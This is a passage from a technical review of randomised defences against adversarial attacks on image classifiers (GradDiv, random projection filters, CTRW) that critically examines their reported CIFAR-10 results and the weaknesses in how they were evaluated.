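- GradDiv-DPP penalises $-\log\det(G^\top G)$, where the columns of $G$ are the gradients scaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that they span.

GradDiv-mean rewards a pair of opposite gradients because their cosine is −1, but GradDiv-DPP penalises the pair heavily because it spans no volume. All three penalties make training computationally intensive, because the weight update has to differentiate through the input gradients. Lee and colleagues left the penalty off at first and then raised it gradually to keep training stable.

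In their theorem, an attack step of size $a$ can raise the expected loss by at most $aM\rho$ plus a term of order $a^2$, where $M$ limits the gradients' length. (For attacks with a per-pixel limit, $\rho$ uses a different norm.) The proof has a gap because it replaces every gradient's length by the maximum, which can make a sum smaller when the gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose two equally likely draws have gradients of $+1$ and $-0.1$ for a single input value. Their directions cancel, so $\rho = 0$, but the average gradient is 0.45, which gives the attacker a clear direction. The bound holds if the length of a gradient is independent of its direction.

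A small average gradient also doesn't mean that adversarial examples are gone, as the two-input network described earlier shows. GradDiv could bring a real benefit if the network predicts from a single draw and GradDiv makes different draws fail on different perturbations. Adv-BNN averages its predictions over draws, so GradDiv can help it only by changing the averaged function.

Lee and colleagues reported that GradDiv improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, including under averaged-gradient attacks, and that adversarial images transferred less well between random draws of the network. On CIFAR-10, they started from the Adv-BNN that had kept a six-point lead over adversarial training in their tests, although averaged Auto-PGD had worked worse on it than a one-step attack. GradDiv trains the network to make averaged gradients even less useful to an attacker. A convincing test would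 need adversarial images made on the noise-free network, a smoothed loss and many random starts. For now, the evidence for GradDiv's gain over the baseline comes from Lee and colleagues' own evaluation.

### Random projection filters

In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, Dong and Xu (2023) replaced 48 of the filters in a ResNet-18's first convolution with random ones. They repeatedly redrew these filters from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/r$, where $r$ is the filter width, and trained only the remaining filters. The design relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a geometric result that enough random projections approximately preserve the distances between points. The later layers can therefore still use the output even though the filters keep changing.

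Dong and Xu said the noise is meant to stop white-box attackers from obtaining precise gradients. Their training attack uses the same set of filters for all ten steps, and the weight update then uses a new set.

The noise worked best near the input. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 63.57% with random filters in the second layer, 53.39% in the sixth and 48.06% in the fourteenth, barely above the 47.69% for adversarial training. Replacing every filter in the first layer lowered clean accuracy to 73.6%.

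In a supplement, Dong and Xu reported five runs whose accuracy under PGD differed by little more than a point, so luck can't explain the gain. Neither the paper nor the supplement contains a test with averaged gradients.

### Constrained trainable random weights

A related design from the same group learns its noise. Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, multiplied the input of one convolution, element by element, by random weights

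$$W = \mu + \sigma \odot z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

Training adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The method is called constrained trainable random weights (CTRW) because it limits the sum of the entries of $\sigma$. The lower limit keeps the gradients of different draws dissimilar, and the upper limit protects clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the limits were about 1,000 and 2,400.

Both papers use the same adversarially trained ResNet-18 as a baseline, so their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fit into one table:

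| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Random projection filters | 83.79% | 62.71% | 61.27% | 64.38% |
| CTRW, no limits | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| CTRW, noise fixed at the lower limit | 82.62% | 65.18% | 67.75% | 72.03% |
| CTRW | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

Without the limits, most entries of $\sigma$ shrank towards zero, as PNI's coefficients do, and nearly all the gain disappeared. Fixing the noise at the lower limit produced 15.6 of CTRW's 17.3-point gain under PGD. As with Learn2Perturb, the amount of noise matters far more than learning where to put it.

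CTRW's accuracy rises as the attacks get stronger, which is a serious warning sign. The baseline's accuracy falls from FGSM to PGD to AutoAttack, as it should, because each attack is stronger than the one before. CTRW's accuracy rises in the same order, so a single gradient step does more damage than 20 steps or the full set of attacks. The random filters have a milder form of the problem, with higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. This is probably partly because AutoAttack stops at the first misclassification, even if it is a chance error.

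The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a class boundary, without a fixed radius. It reduced the baseline to 0.35% accuracy but left the random filters at 79.43% and CTRW at 82.45%, almost their clean accuracy. DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, so a new random draw can easily restore the correct answer. Croce and Hein had dropped the FAB attack from their tests of random networks for the same reason.

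In the main CTRW tests, the attacker uses one draw of the weights for the whole attack, and the network then classifies the result with another. This is the weakest way to attack a random network, and PNI had also seemed to gain nearly seven points under it in Lee and colleagues' tests. In *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints* (2023), Ma and colleagues report what they call an EOT test. It draws new weights at every PGD step but does not average over several draws, so $T$ is still 1. They also retrained the network for this test.

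Even this small change removed most of the gain. Ma and colleagues reported accuracy 6.8% above the baseline and 13.4% below the original CTRW result. If these are percentage points, they are inconsistent with the scores in the table, since the first implies an accuracy of 59.0% and the second 56.1%. The change would then have removed 61% of the gain by the first figure or 77% by the second, before any averaging. Ma and colleagues explained that resampling brings the attacker's gradient closer to the gradient of the network that makes the prediction. Averaging over many draws should do this more effectively.

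The supplement also contains a useful figure for judging PNI. Ma and colleagues adversarially trained four ResNets without noise, using a newer training recipe, and compared them with published results:

| Network | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD | PNI, clean | PNI, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 75.34% | 48.62% | 84.90% | 45.90% |
| ResNet-32 | 77.66% | 48.77% | 85.90% | 43.50% |
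| ResNet-44 | 80.35% | 49.60% | 84.70% | 48.50% |
| ResNet-56 | 80.91% | 50.27% | 86.80% | 46.30% |

The networks without noise were more robust at all four depths, even though PNI's figures come from a single-draw attack, but their clean accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower. On ResNet-20, the new recipe alone raised robust accuracy 9.5 points above the baseline in the PNI paper, more than the 6.8 points that PNI had added. A new design compared only with published PNI results can therefore outperform them through better adversarial training alone.

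### Later uses of random filters

Nobody outside the original groups seems to have published an averaged-gradient test of GradDiv, random projection filters or CTRW. Two follow-ups use random filters. One of them, *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, makes Dong and Xu's method deterministic in its experiments. It fixes a few sets of random filters before training, trains one model with each set, and takes a majority vote. The result is an ordinary ensemble whose gradients do not change between runs, so it is much easier to test than a network that keeps drawing new filters.

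*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adopts the filters to defend networks that analyse medical images. Random filters replace some of the convolution kernels in one network, Robust-MAIL, and all of them in another, RPAN. The justification is again that randomness hinders white-box attackers, but the paper describes the filters as fixed. If this means they never change after training, a white-box attacker knows them and can compute exact gradients. Any robustness would then have to come from what the rest of the network learned, and ordinary PGD with enough steps would measure it fairly.
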